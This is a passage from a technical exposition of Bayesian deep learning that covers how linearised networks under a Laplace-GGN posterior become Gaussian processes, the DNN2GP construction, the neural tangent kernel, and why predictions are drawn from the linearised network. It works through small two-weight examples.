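Here rₙ is the residual of example n. Multiplying both sides by J(x) S0 gives J(x)(θ* − m0) on the right, which is the difference between the network's output and the prior mean. On the left, each product J(x) S0 J(xₙ)ᵀ is a kernel value. The result is

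f(x, θ*) = m(x) + Σₙ k(x, xₙ) rₙ.

The trained network's output at any input is therefore the prior mean plus a sum of the kernel's values between that input and each training input, weighted by the training residuals. An example that the network fits perfectly contributes nothing. In the two-weight network the residual is 0.5, and the formula gives −x + 4x × 0.5 = x, which matches the trained network's output.

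For regression, this expression is the GP's posterior mean. The residuals are (yₙ − f(xₙ, θ*))/σ², so the network's outputs at the training inputs are y − σ²r, where r is the vector of residuals. Setting these equal to m + Kr gives r = (K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m), the same vector that multiplies Kₓ in the posterior mean. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, derives the same coefficients by treating regression as a constrained optimisation problem, in which each coefficient is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint that ties the model's output at one training input to the weights.

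The result depends on training having reached a stationary point. Suppose again that training of the two-weight network stopped at a = b = 0.9. The kernel is then 3.24xx′ and the prior mean is −0.81x. The posterior mean at x = 1 is −0.81 + (3.24/4.24) × 2.31 ≈ 0.96, whereas the network outputs 0.81. The GP's mean is the output of the linearised network at the refined weights, which are about 0.98 each. Immer and colleagues assume a converged MAP estimate when they centre the GP's posterior on the network's output. Immer also gives a formula for the mean that holds without this assumption.

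It also depends on where the prior is centred. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) states the equivalence with the trained network's output as the GP's mean function, which corresponds to m0 = θ* in the formula for m(x). The kernel and the regression variance stay the same. But conditioning on the training targets then moves the mean away from the trained network, because the residuals at a MAP estimate are generally not zero. In the two-weight example, the prior mean becomes x and the posterior mean becomes x + (4x/5) × 0.5 = 1.4x, because conditioning fits the mean a second time to an observation already used in training.

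### Several outputs and the softmax

For a network with C outputs, J(x) has C rows and k(x, x′) is a C by C matrix whose entry in row c and column d is the covariance between output c at x and output d at x′. The formulas above keep the same form, but K is now an NC by NC matrix with one C by C block for each pair of training inputs, and L has the matrices Λₙ as blocks along its diagonal.

The blocks of K are not diagonal in general, because all outputs share the hidden-layer weights. The final-layer weights contribute nothing to the covariance between outputs, since each feeds only one output. In their multi-output formulas, Immer and colleagues assume an independent GP for each output. This replaces one NC by NC matrix with C matrices of size N by N, but it is an additional approximation beyond the equivalence because it discards the covariance between outputs.

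The softmax causes another difficulty: because the rows of its Λ sum to zero, Λ has no inverse. The posterior covariance in Immer's thesis and in the later paper contains L⁻¹, which does not exist in this case. Antorán Cabiscol, in a derivation about drawing posterior samples, rewrites the central matrix as

(K + L⁻¹)⁻¹ = L (I + KL)⁻¹.

The right-hand side does not contain L⁻¹ and exists for every softmax. KL has the same nonzero eigenvalues as L^(1/2) K L^(1/2), all of them positive, so every eigenvalue of I + KL is at least 1 and I + KL is invertible.

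The Woodbury identity remains true with this replacement. The bracket in the proof becomes L − (I + LK) L (I + KL)⁻¹, and since (I + LK)L = L(I + KL), it is again zero. The posterior covariance of the outputs at x, for any of the usual likelihoods, is then

k(x, x) − Kₓ L (I + KL)⁻¹ Kₓᵀ.

To illustrate the singular direction, suppose there are two classes, one training example with p = (0.5, 0.5), and K = 4I, so that the two scores have independent priors with variance 4 at that input. The matrix Λ has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. The formula gives a posterior covariance at that input with 8/3 on the diagonal and 4/3 off it. The variance of the difference between the two scores falls from 8 to 8/3, while the variance of their sum stays at 8 because the training example provides no information about the sum.

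The form without an inverse is also safer with a sigmoid. When the network gives a training example a probability of 0.999999, Λ is about 10⁻⁶ and its inverse is about a million. With K = 4, such an example lowers a prior variance of 4 by only about 0.000016. In classification, most of the reduction in variance comes from examples whose predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1.

### What exactly is equivalent

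In the regression case, both descriptions have a Gaussian posterior and the calculations match term by term. The equivalence is more general than that. Whatever the likelihood, the targets depend on the weights only through the function values at the training inputs, f_N, so for any new input x

p(y, f_N, f(x)) = p(y | f_N) p(f_N, f(x)).

The linear model and the GP share the likelihood p(y | f_N). They also share p(f_N, f(x)), because the prior on the weights gives the function values exactly the joint Gaussian distribution that defines the GP. Under exact inference, the two models therefore have the same posterior over functions, predictions and marginal likelihood, for both regression and classification. Immer also attributes this equivalence to the shared prior over functions.

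The equivalence holds for networks of any width. Many other results relating networks to GPs hold only as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, and Rasmussen and Williams note that finite networks whose features adapt during learning are much harder to treat. Linearisation avoids this difficulty by fixing the features at θ*. For example, the two-weight network has a single hidden unit, and its linearised model is exactly a GP.

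With a classification likelihood, both descriptions need an approximate posterior. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, applied Laplace's method to the function values of a GP classifier. If K is invertible, the GP's negative log joint, as a function of f_N, has Hessian K⁻¹ + L, and its gradient is zero where f_N = m + Kr. The trained network's outputs satisfy this equation, as shown above, so they are the GP's most probable function values. If L is also invertible, the inverse of K⁻¹ + L is K − K(K + L⁻¹)⁻¹K, which is the covariance that the Laplace-GGN posterior over the weights implies at the training inputs. Applying Laplace's method to the weights or to the function values therefore gives the same Gaussian over functions.

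| Step | Exact or approximate |
|---|---|
| From the original network to the linearised network | Approximate, with an error of second order in θ − θ* |
| From the linearised network to the GP | Exact for any likelihood and any width, given a Gaussian prior on the weights |
| From the GP to its posterior, with Gaussian noise | Exact |
| From the GP to a Gaussian posterior, in classification | Approximate, with the same result in weights and functions under Laplace's method |
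| To a cheaper posterior for a large network | Approximate, with different errors in weights and functions |

The last row matters in practice. Immer and colleagues describe the approximations that reduce computation as complementary, because those in weight space simplify the covariance between weights, whereas those in function space use fewer training examples. Two such methods usually give different predictions even when they start from the same model.

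The equivalence also applies to functions, not weights. Different features and priors can give the same kernel and hence the same GP. For example, a model with the single feature 2x and one standard normal weight has the kernel 4xx′, the same as the two-weight network at a = b = 1. The two models therefore give identical results in every GP calculation, and recovering the posterior of a and b requires the Jacobian.

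### A kernel of limited rank

The kernel matrix K for any set of inputs has the form J S0 Jᵀ, where J has P columns, so its rank is at most P. For the digits dataset described earlier, 1,260 examples with ten outputs give 12,600 function values, but the two-layer network has only 6,310 weights, so at least 6,290 of K's eigenvalues are zero. K therefore has no inverse, but the posterior formulas only need the inverse of K + L⁻¹ or I + KL, and both are invertible.

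Limited rank also restricts the process to functions that equal the prior mean plus a linear combination of P fixed features. In the two-weight example both features equal x, so the rank is 1, and a single noise-free observation at any x other than 0 would determine the function everywhere. Even the noisy observation at x = 1 reduces the variance fivefold at every input, for example from 40,000 to 8,000 at x = 100.

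By contrast, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), whose correlations fade within a few units, corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features, according to Rasmussen and Williams. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) presents GPs in general as linear models with infinite sums of features, which practitioners truncate for computation. A linearised network needs no truncation because it already has a finite number of features.

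Antorán Cabiscol approximated a GP with 500 random cosine features and conditioned it on 5,000 data points lying close together. With so few features, the data used up the model's degrees of freedom, so away from the data it extrapolated arbitrarily and with too little uncertainty, a failure known as variance starvation. The exact GP did not have this problem. A small linearised network could fail in the same way on a large dataset.

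When a network has far more features than training outputs, the number of training outputs, not P, limits the rank of K. The remaining feature directions keep the posterior variance from shrinking to zero. For regression with S0 = δ⁻¹I, the Jacobian at a new input x is the sum of a linear combination of the training Jacobians and a part J⊥(x) orthogonal to all of them. The posterior variance at x is at least (1/δ)‖J⊥(x)‖², however many times the same training inputs are repeated with fresh noise.

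Miani's thesis derives an exact posterior under admittedly extreme assumptions, and the only uncertainty left in it is this floor, with 1 in place of 1/δ. In the two-weight network, every Jacobian is a multiple of (1, 1), so J⊥(x) is zero and the floor is zero at every input, including x = 100.

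## Recasting a trained network as Gaussian process regression, and the neural tangent kernel

The GP of the linearised network keeps the original likelihood, so in classification its posterior still needs an approximation. The earlier DNN2GP method, from *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (Khan, Abedi and colleagues, 2019), instead starts from the Laplace-GGN posterior, which is already Gaussian, and constructs a regression problem that has exactly this posterior.

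### From the posterior to a regression problem

DNN2GP has three steps. The first computes the Laplace-GGN posterior of the trained network, N(θ*, (G + δI)⁻¹). The second builds a linear model with the Jacobians as features and the usual prior N(0, δ⁻¹I) on the weights. Its targets are transformed outputs, one for each training example:

ỹ = J(x)θ* + Λ⁻¹r.

Here r is still the observed target minus the predicted mean. Khan and colleagues define r as the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, which has the opposite sign, so their formula reads J(x)θ* − Λ⁻¹r. The linear model is

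ỹ = J(x)θ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Λ⁻¹).

The third step works directly with the function h(x) = J(x)θ. By the argument of the previous section, h is a GP with mean zero and kernel δ⁻¹J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, and ỹ is a noisy observation of h.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the Laplace-GGN posterior equals the exact posterior of this linear model. To prove it, note that the log density of a Gaussian N(μ, Σ) is, up to a constant, −½θᵀΣ⁻¹θ + θᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Two Gaussians are therefore equal if they agree on Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ, which, up to a factor of −½ in the first, are known as the natural parameters. For the Laplace-GGN posterior Σ⁻¹ = G + δI, and so

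Σ⁻¹μ = Gθ* + δθ*.

At the MAP estimate the gradient of the log joint is zero, which means that δθ* = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀrₙ. Substituting this gives

Σ⁻¹μ = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀΛₙ ( J(xₙ)θ* + Λₙ⁻¹rₙ ) = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀΛₙỹₙ.

The log of the posterior density is then a constant plus

−(δ/2)‖θ‖² + Σₙ [ −½θᵀJ(xₙ)ᵀΛₙJ(xₙ)θ + θᵀJ(xₙ)ᵀΛₙỹₙ ].

Adding −½ỹₙᵀΛₙỹₙ to each bracket changes only the constant, and it completes the square:

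−½ ( ỹₙ − J(xₙ)θ )ᵀ Λₙ ( ỹₙ − J(xₙ)θ ).

This is the log density of a Gaussian observation ỹₙ with mean J(xₙ)θ and covariance Λₙ⁻¹. The whole expression is the log prior plus the log-likelihood of the linear model, which proves the theorem.

The proof requires only that the gradient has the form features times a vector, and the Hessian has the form features times a matrix times features transposed. Any approximation with this structure gives its own linear model and kernel. For instance, Khan and colleagues suggest building the features from loss gradients rather than full Jacobians to reduce computation.

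Λ must also be invertible, which the paper ensures by assuming that the loss is strictly convex in the outputs. Squared error and the two-class logistic loss meet this condition, but the softmax loss does not, and its Λ is singular. Fixing one class's score at zero makes Λ invertible.

### Noise that differs from point to point

In the coin example from the first section, the model has one weight and J = 1. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the MAP estimate was θ* ≈ 0.90, with a probability of heads p ≈ 0.71 and Λ ≈ 0.206. The transformation turns each head into the real number 0.90 + 1/p ≈ 2.31 and each tail into 0.90 − 1/(1 − p) ≈ −2.56, both with noise variance 1/0.206 ≈ 4.86. The ten transformed outputs have mean 1.33. Linear regression with a standard normal prior shrinks this mean by a factor of 2.06/3.06, to 0.90, with posterior precision 3.06. The Laplace approximation gave the same mean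 and precision. The regression could not have found θ*, because computing the transformed outputs requires it.

All the coin tosses have the same noise variance because they share one predicted probability. In a network, the predicted probability changes with the input, so the noise variance does too, which makes the model heteroscedastic. For two classes the noise variance is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 9.5 at p = 0.88 and 101 at p = 0.99. This is why confidently classified examples barely reduced the variance in the previous section.

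If the network assigns probability 0.99 to class 1 and the label is 0, the transformed output lies 100 below J(x)θ*, with a noise standard deviation of only 10. This confident mistake still has a limited effect on the weights, because the regression multiplies that distance by the precision, which recovers the ordinary residual of −0.99.

### Turning predictions back into labels

The GP predicts ỹ at a new input, whereas a user wants y. Solving the definition of ỹ for y gives the map in the other direction. For squared loss it is

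y = ỹ + f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ*,

a shift by a known amount, so the prediction is Gaussian with mean f(x, θ*) and variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ + σ², where Σ is the Laplace-GGN covariance. Khan and colleagues tried this on a one-dimensional regression problem from which they had removed the data between x = 1.5 and x = 3. Their network had one hidden layer of 32 units. In the gap, DNN2GP gave wider uncertainty than either a standard GP or predictions sampled from the network with a diagonal Gaussian over its weights.

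For two classes the map is y = p + Λ(ỹ − J(x)θ*), and the prediction is Gaussian with

mean p, variance Λ + Λ² J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ.

The paper interprets the first term of the variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. For the coin they are 0.206 and 0.014. Their sum, 0.220, is slightly too large, because a binary outcome with mean 0.71 has variance 0.206 whatever the source of the uncertainty. The excess comes from giving a binary variable a Gaussian distribution.

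The split also needs careful interpretation. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where a small convolutional network (LeNet-5) reached about 68% accuracy, the epistemic term was far smaller than the aleatoric one, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the network was not flexible enough. But the formula suggests that even a flexible model can be expected to have a small epistemic share, because in the two-class case the epistemic term is the larger one only if the variance of the output exceeds 1/Λ, which is at least 4.

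### Two Gaussian processes for the same network

DNN2GP and the GP of Immer and colleagues model different functions with the same kernel. DNN2GP models J(x)θ, while Immer and colleagues model the linearised network, which is J(x)θ plus the offset f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ*. The offset is known, so it does not affect the covariances.

| | DNN2GP | GP of the linearised network |
|---|---|---|
| Function | J(x)θ | J(x)θ + f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ* |
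| Prior mean, for a zero-mean weight prior | 0 | f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ* |
| Kernel | δ⁻¹J(x)J(x′)ᵀ | δ⁻¹J(x)J(x′)ᵀ |
| Observations | transformed outputs ỹ | original targets y |
| Likelihood | Gaussian with covariance Λ⁻¹ | the original one |
| Laplace's method | used to construct the model | used on the finished model |

In regression, ỹ is y minus the offset, and the two models differ only by this offset. For the two-weight network the offset is −x, so the observation y = 1.5 at x = 1 becomes ỹ = 2.5. With kernel 4xx′ and noise variance 1, the posterior mean of J(x)θ at x = 2 is (8/5) × 2.5 = 4. Adding the offset of −2 gives 2, as before, and the variance is 3.2 in both models.

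In classification the two models differ, although they give the same Gaussian over functions at the MAP estimate. DNN2GP has an exact posterior because it replaces the Bernoulli or categorical likelihood with a Gaussian surrogate. Immer places the surrogate directly on y, which multiplies the kernel by Λ on each side. The choice of likelihood affects the predictions. If the network gives a probability of 0.99 at some input but its output score there has variance 16, the surrogate's mean is still 0.99. Averaging the sigmoid over the same Gaussian gives about 0.85, because a large part of the distribution lies at much lower scores.

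### Each step of a variational optimiser as a regression

The Laplace approximation is defined at a minimum of the loss, so Theorem 1 does not cover the weights an optimiser visits before reaching one. For these weights, Khan and colleagues use variational online generalised Gauss-Newton, which maintains a Gaussian N(μₜ, Σₜ) throughout training, samples weights from it and linearises the network at each sample. Its updates resemble those of RMSprop, an optimiser that scales each weight's step using a running average of squared gradients.

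With step size β and one sample θₛ per step, the update is

Σₜ₊₁⁻¹ = (1 − β)Σₜ⁻¹ + β(G + δI),

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + βΣₜ₊₁ ( Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀrₙ − δμₜ ),

where G, J and r come from the network at θₛ. Theorem 2 states that the new Gaussian is the exact posterior of another linear regression. Its transformed outputs are J(x)μₜ + Λ⁻¹r, its noise covariance is (βΛ)⁻¹, and its prior on the weights is N(mₜ, Vₜ), with

Vₜ⁻¹ = (1 − β)Σₜ⁻¹ + βδI and mₜ = (1 − β)VₜΣₜ⁻¹μₜ.

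The proof matches natural parameters as before. In function space, each step is a GP regression with prior mean J(x)mₜ and kernel J(x)VₜJ(x′)ᵀ. This prior changes from step to step because it blends the original prior with the previous step's Gaussian.

With a step size of β = 0.1, each example has ten times its normal noise variance, and the new prior includes nine tenths of the previous Gaussian's precision. With β = 1, the new prior is the original prior, with no contribution from the previous Gaussian. A variant the paper calls OGGN evaluates the derivatives at the mean instead of at a sample. An OGGN step with β = 1 is the refinement step described earlier, which took the two-weight network from a = b = 0.9 to 0.98. OGGN converges to a minimum of the ordinary training loss, whereas the sampling version optimises the variational objective.

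The full covariance matrices are too large for real networks, so Khan and colleagues ran diagonal versions of both algorithms and computed the kernel on a subset of the data. This makes the equality with regression on the full Jacobians only approximate.

### The neural tangent kernel

With δ = 1, the DNN2GP kernel is J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had introduced this kernel in 2018, without any posterior in view, to describe training by gradient descent, and named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Suppose the weights follow the gradient of the log-likelihood in infinitely small steps, so that dθ/dt = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀrₙ. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

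df(x)/dt = Σₙ J(x)J(xₙ)ᵀ rₙ.

Each training example moves the output at x in proportion to its residual and to the kernel value between x and that example's input. This is true at any width, but the kernel depends on the current weights. In the two-weight network, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, which is zero at a = b = 0 and 2xx′ at a = b = 1.

DNN2GP uses the NTK of a finite network at its trained weights. Khan and colleagues plotted this kernel for LeNet-5 on 300 MNIST digits, summing the diagonal of each C by C block to get one number per pair of images. Images of the same digit had visibly correlated outputs. They attribute the pattern to learning, but they show no kernel from an untrained network, and images of the same digit already resemble one another. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) cites better evidence for the role of learning, from 2020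 experiments in which a finite network's kernel became dependent on the data during training.

### Two kernels at infinite width

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a GP as the layer grows. Lee and others extended the result to deep networks in 2018. The output of such a network is a sum over hidden units with independent weights, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian as the width grows. The covariance of the untrained network's output in this limit is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, written K here. Conditioning this GP on data gives exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) warns against confusing K with the NTK.

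A small case shows how they differ. Take f(x) = n^(−1/2) Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(wⱼx), with n hidden units and standard normal weights. As n grows,

K(x, x′) = E[ tanh(wx) tanh(wx′) ],

Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + xx′ E[ (1 − tanh²(wx))(1 − tanh²(wx′)) ],

where Θ is the limit of the NTK. The output weights contribute K to the NTK, and the hidden weights contribute the rest. The limit Θ is the same for every random initialisation, and Jacot and colleagues proved that it also stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a sufficiently wide network follows its own linearisation around the initial weights θ₀ throughout training.

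### Why gradient descent does not sample from a posterior

For the linearised network with squared loss, the equation for df/dt has an exact solution. Trained to convergence on inputs X with targets y, the network computes

f(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ( y − f(X, θ₀) ).

The initial function f(x, θ₀) is a random draw from the GP with kernel K, and the formula is linear in f(x, θ₀), so the outputs of trained networks with different initialisations also follow a GP. Lee and colleagues derived this GP's mean and covariance, and found that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

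An example with one training input x₁ and one new input x shows why. Suppose K gives variance 1 at both inputs and covariance 0.5 between them, while Θ gives variance 2 at both and covariance 1.4. After training on a noise-free target y, the output at x is f(x, θ₀) + 0.7(y − f(x₁, θ₀)), where 0.7 = 1.4/2. Its variance over initialisations is 1 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.79.

| Distribution at the new input | Mean | Variance |
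|---|---|---|
| Networks trained by gradient descent | 0.7y | 0.79 |
| GP posterior with prior kernel K | 0.5y | 0.75 |
| GP posterior with prior kernel Θ | 0.7y | 1.02 |

With no data, the networks have covariance K, so K would have to be the prior covariance. Conditioning on y would then give a mean of 0.5y, but gradient descent gives 0.7y because it uses Θ to generalise from one input to the other. The prior can match the untrained covariance and also give the trained mean only if Θ is a multiple of K. According to Lee and colleagues, this holds for a network with identity activations and no biases, and for training only the last layer, where the tangent kernel is K itself.

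Khan and colleagues point out that DNN2GP does not have this difficulty. Its randomness comes from a Gaussian prior on all the weights of a linear model, and passing that prior through the Jacobian produces the same kernel that the conditioning uses.

### Training that does match a posterior

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, attribute the mismatch to missing prior variance. The initial function has covariance K, but matching the posterior requires Θ. They add to each network a random function with covariance Θ − K and keep it fixed during training. This function is the Jacobian at θ₀ times a newly sampled weight vector whose last-layer entries are set to zero. In the example, it raises the variance after training by 1 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.23, from 0.79 to the exact posterior's 1.02. In the infinite-width limit, each modified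 network, once trained, is an exact sample from the posterior with prior kernel Θ and noise-free targets.

Real targets have noise. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, add the penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the squared loss, where β is now a penalty strength. A wide network then converges to

f(x, θ₀) + Θ(x, X) ( Θ(X, X) + βI )⁻¹ ( y − f(X, θ₀) ),

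the posterior mean of a GP with noise variance β. In the terms of the previous section, this is the GP of the network linearised at θ₀ with a prior centred there too. Others had used the penalty before, but on the unproven assumption that the network stays close to its linearisation. The new proof covers this. It shows that the gap between the two shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. A modified, "shifted" network also lets the user choose the prior mean, where standard training imposes a random initial function. The result concerns the mean only. With β = 0.5 in the example, the variance over initialisations is 0.75, while the posterior variance is 1.22.

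The same distinction affects random network distillation, a way to detect unfamiliar inputs that takes little compute. It trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights, and uses the remaining error at an input as a measure of novelty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that at infinite width, half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. Like the ensemble's variance, this error is therefore not Bayesian. They also designed a replacement for the random target that makes the errors match a posterior, and an algorithm that then draws exact, independent samples from that posterior.

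Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to finite networks. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearisations. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) compares 100 networks at each of two widths, 700 and 1,000, with the GP that gradient descent should produce, though each network had only two training points. Liu, Tai and colleagues are more sceptical in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025). They added a layer to a network and updated the NTK to match, but the prediction errors of the two did not change in the same way. They also found that a GP kernel that ignores training predicted about as well as the NTK. The first result is direct evidence against the equivalence, while the second shows only that prediction error does not distinguish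 the two kernels well.

A finite network can also have a GP posterior, provided the prior is on the weights of its linearisation. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this to the distribution of quarks inside the proton. It takes the network's tangent kernel at selected stages of training and puts a Gaussian prior on the displacement of the weights from their values at each stage. The posterior mean minimises the misfit to the data plus a quadratic penalty on the displacement, and the posterior covariance gives the error bars. The prior is valid at the start of training, but at later stages it uses the data twice, as in the two-weight example with the prior centred on θ*.

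## Why predictions should come from the linearised network

The Laplace-GGN posterior q(θ) is a distribution over weights. To predict a target, one also needs a function that turns weights into outputs, and there are two candidates, the original network and its linear expansion. Averaging the original network over the posterior gives the BNN predictive, named after Bayesian neural networks:

p_BNN(y | x) = ∫ p(y | f(x, θ)) q(θ) dθ.

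Averaging the expansion gives the GLM predictive:

p_GLM(y | x) = ∫ p(y | f_lin(x, θ)) q(θ) dθ.

Sampled Laplace and linearised Laplace use the same likelihood and the same Laplace-GGN posterior, but the first uses the BNN predictive and the second the GLM predictive. According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), Lawrence dropped MacKay's linearisation step and sampled weights instead, so the severe underfitting he reported was in the BNN predictive.

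The choice matters even for the two-weight network f = a·b·x. Under its Laplace-GGN posterior, a and b each have mean 1 and variance 1.2, and their covariance is −0.8. At the training input x = 1 the original network outputs ab, whose mean is

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The variance of this product is 2.88. The linearised network outputs a + b − 1, which has mean 1 and variance 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.6 = 0.8. The trained network outputs 1 and the observed target is 1.5, so the BNN predictive has lost most of the fit at the only training point.

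### The consistency argument

Immer and colleagues argue for the GLM predictive because it is consistent with the posterior. A Bayesian posterior predictive averages a model's likelihood over the same model's posterior. The Laplace-GGN posterior belongs to the linearised network, so the likelihood should use f_lin. The BNN predictive instead combines this posterior with the original network's likelihood, and Immer and colleagues conclude that this mismatch, rather than the posterior itself, causes the underfitting.

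The argument is sound for the GLM. But the original aim was to approximate the predictions of the Bayesian neural network, and a consistent prediction from a different model could still be far from those. In the two-weight example, we can easily compute the true predictions by integrating numerically over the weights.

| Posterior over the weights | Function | Mean at x = 1 | Variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
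| Exact | original network | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Laplace-GGN | original network | 0.2 | 2.88 |
| Laplace-GGN | linearised network | 1 | 0.8 |
| Laplace with the full Hessian | original network | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| Laplace with the full Hessian | linearised network | 1 | 1 |

The GLM predictive has almost the right variance, and its mean is 0.18 too high. Averaging the original network over the full-Hessian posterior gives a better mean but more than twice the right variance.

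Consistency would not help if the observed target were 0 instead of 1.5. The MAP estimate would then be a = b = 0, where the Jacobian is zero, so the linearised network would output exactly 0 at every input, with no uncertainty from the weights. The exact posterior variance of the output is about 0.44 at x = 1 and grows as x², so the GLM predictive would be consistent but badly overconfident at large x.

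The argument also doesn't explain all of the underfitting. It concerns the GGN matrix, so it doesn't apply to sampling from a Laplace posterior that uses the full Hessian, yet the table shows excess variance there too. The case for the GLM predictive therefore also needs an explanation of how the BNN predictive goes wrong, comparisons with a trustworthy reference posterior, and good results on held-out data. Foong and colleagues compared linearised Laplace with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference, on a regression problem with noisy samples of a sine wave and a gap in the inputs. Both methods were confident near the data and uncertain in the gap.

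### Where the underfitting comes from

The two predictives differ because of the network's second derivatives. Expanding the original network one order further around θ* and averaging over the posterior gives

E[f(x, θ)] ≈ f(x, θ*) + ½ Σᵢ vᵢhᵢ.

The sum runs over the principal directions of the Gaussian, where vᵢ is the posterior variance along direction i and hᵢ is the second derivative of the output along it. The GLM predictive does not include this sum. In the two-weight network, the direction in which a rises as b falls has variance 2 and second derivative −1, so it lowers the mean by 1. The direction in which both rise has variance 0.4 and second derivative 1, so it raises the mean by 0.2. Together they move the mean output from 1 to 0.2. The first direction also accounts for 2 of the 2.88 units of the output's variance.

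The first direction keeps the prior variance 1/δ because the linearised output does not change along it. This variance therefore does not affect the GLM's predictions. For example, the weights a = 3, b = −1 lie two standard deviations from the centre and still give a linearised output of 1 at x = 1, but the original network outputs −3 with the same weights.

The GGN matrix leaves second derivatives out of the calculation of the posterior's width, but the BNN predictive includes them. In a large network, their effect adds up over many directions. The ten-million-weight classifier described earlier has at least 9.5 million directions with variance 1/δ. If the second derivative of an output averaged only 10⁻⁶ along them, the output would shift by about 4.75/δ.

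*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) explains the same problem through geometry. Many weight settings give the same function. In the network w₁·max(0, w₂x), for example, dividing w₁ by a positive number and multiplying w₂ by it leaves the function unchanged. Such settings form curves in weight space, like the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. A Gaussian cannot bend to follow a curve, so it spreads along the tangent line, where the original network's function does change. Linearising the network straightens the curves into lines, which a Gaussian can follow.

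If this explanation is right, underfitting should decrease when the data determine more directions. Roy and colleagues kept the number of weights fixed and added training data, which raises the rank of the GGN matrix, and found that sampled Laplace underfitted less. Immer and colleagues' results on the banana dataset, a synthetic two-class problem in two dimensions, fit the same pattern. The BNN predictive was slightly better with one hidden layer than with two, and failed completely with three.

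### A step function with a reference answer

Immer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that also has only two weights, w and b. There are six training inputs, −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6, with label 0 for the negative ones and label 1 for the positive ones. The output is

f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b),

which goes through a sigmoid, and both weights have standard normal priors. The data leave the position and steepness of the step uncertain, but the slope w should clearly be positive. For reference, they drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These samples were skewed in w and essentially all had w > 0.

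The Laplace-GGN posterior is symmetric around the MAP estimate, so it cannot reproduce the skew. The MAP estimate is w ≈ 0.41 and b = 0, and the posterior standard deviation of w is about 0.58, so roughly a quarter of the samples have a negative slope. In the original network, each of these samples gives a step that falls from a high probability of label 1 on the left to a low one on the right.

At the input x = 3, which lies between two training inputs with label 1, the trained network gives label 1 a probability of 0.99. For a posterior sample with w = −0.3 and b = 0, the original network gives 0.03, while the linearised network gives 0.77 because it continues the trend at the MAP estimate and does not follow the tanh to its other end. Averaged over the posterior, the BNN predictive is about 0.73 and the GLM predictive about 0.89. The distribution of the BNN's predicted probabilities has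 two peaks, near 0 and near 1, whereas the Monte Carlo reference and the GLM predictive have a single peak near 1.

Using the full Hessian narrowed the posterior, but the BNN predictive still underfitted, which is further evidence that the Gaussian shape is part of the problem. The GLM predictive came closest to the reference, even though the Laplace-GGN posterior was the widest of the Gaussians compared.

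### Changing the posterior instead

Roy and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch between the posterior and the function used for predictions by changing the posterior instead of the function. Their method, Laplace diffusion, predicts with the original network and replaces the Gaussian with a random walk through weight space. At each small step it recomputes the GGN matrix at the current weights and moves only in directions that change the outputs on the training data. This lets the samples follow the curved geometry of the network, which one fixed Gaussian cannot do. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step.

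On the MNIST digits, Laplace diffusion with the original network reached 98.7% accuracy, against 14.6% for sampled Laplace and 92.6% for linearised Laplace. All three used the same prior precision, rather than the best setting for each method. The result still qualifies the claim by Immer and colleagues that the posterior is not at fault, because the original network predicts well with a posterior that suits it. Miani's thesis likewise describes the underfitting of non-linearised Laplace as a misalignment between the shape of the posterior and the directions that leave the function unchanged. The GLM predictive has the practical advantage of using the existing Gaussian posterior, whereas the diffusion needs new GGN computations at every step.

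Shrinking the Gaussian is a cruder remedy, and it explains an apparent counterexample. Ritter and colleagues predicted with the original network and did not see severe underfitting. Immer and colleagues attribute this to damping, an extra approximation in their posterior. KFAC approximates each layer's block of the GGN matrix by a Kronecker product Q ⊗ W, where each eigenvalue is a product qw of one eigenvalue from each factor. Adding the prior precision gives qw + δ. The sum is no longer a Kronecker product, so Ritter and colleagues used

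(Q + √δ I) ⊗ (W + √δ I),

whose eigenvalues are

(q + √δ)(w + √δ) = qw + δ + √δ(q + w).

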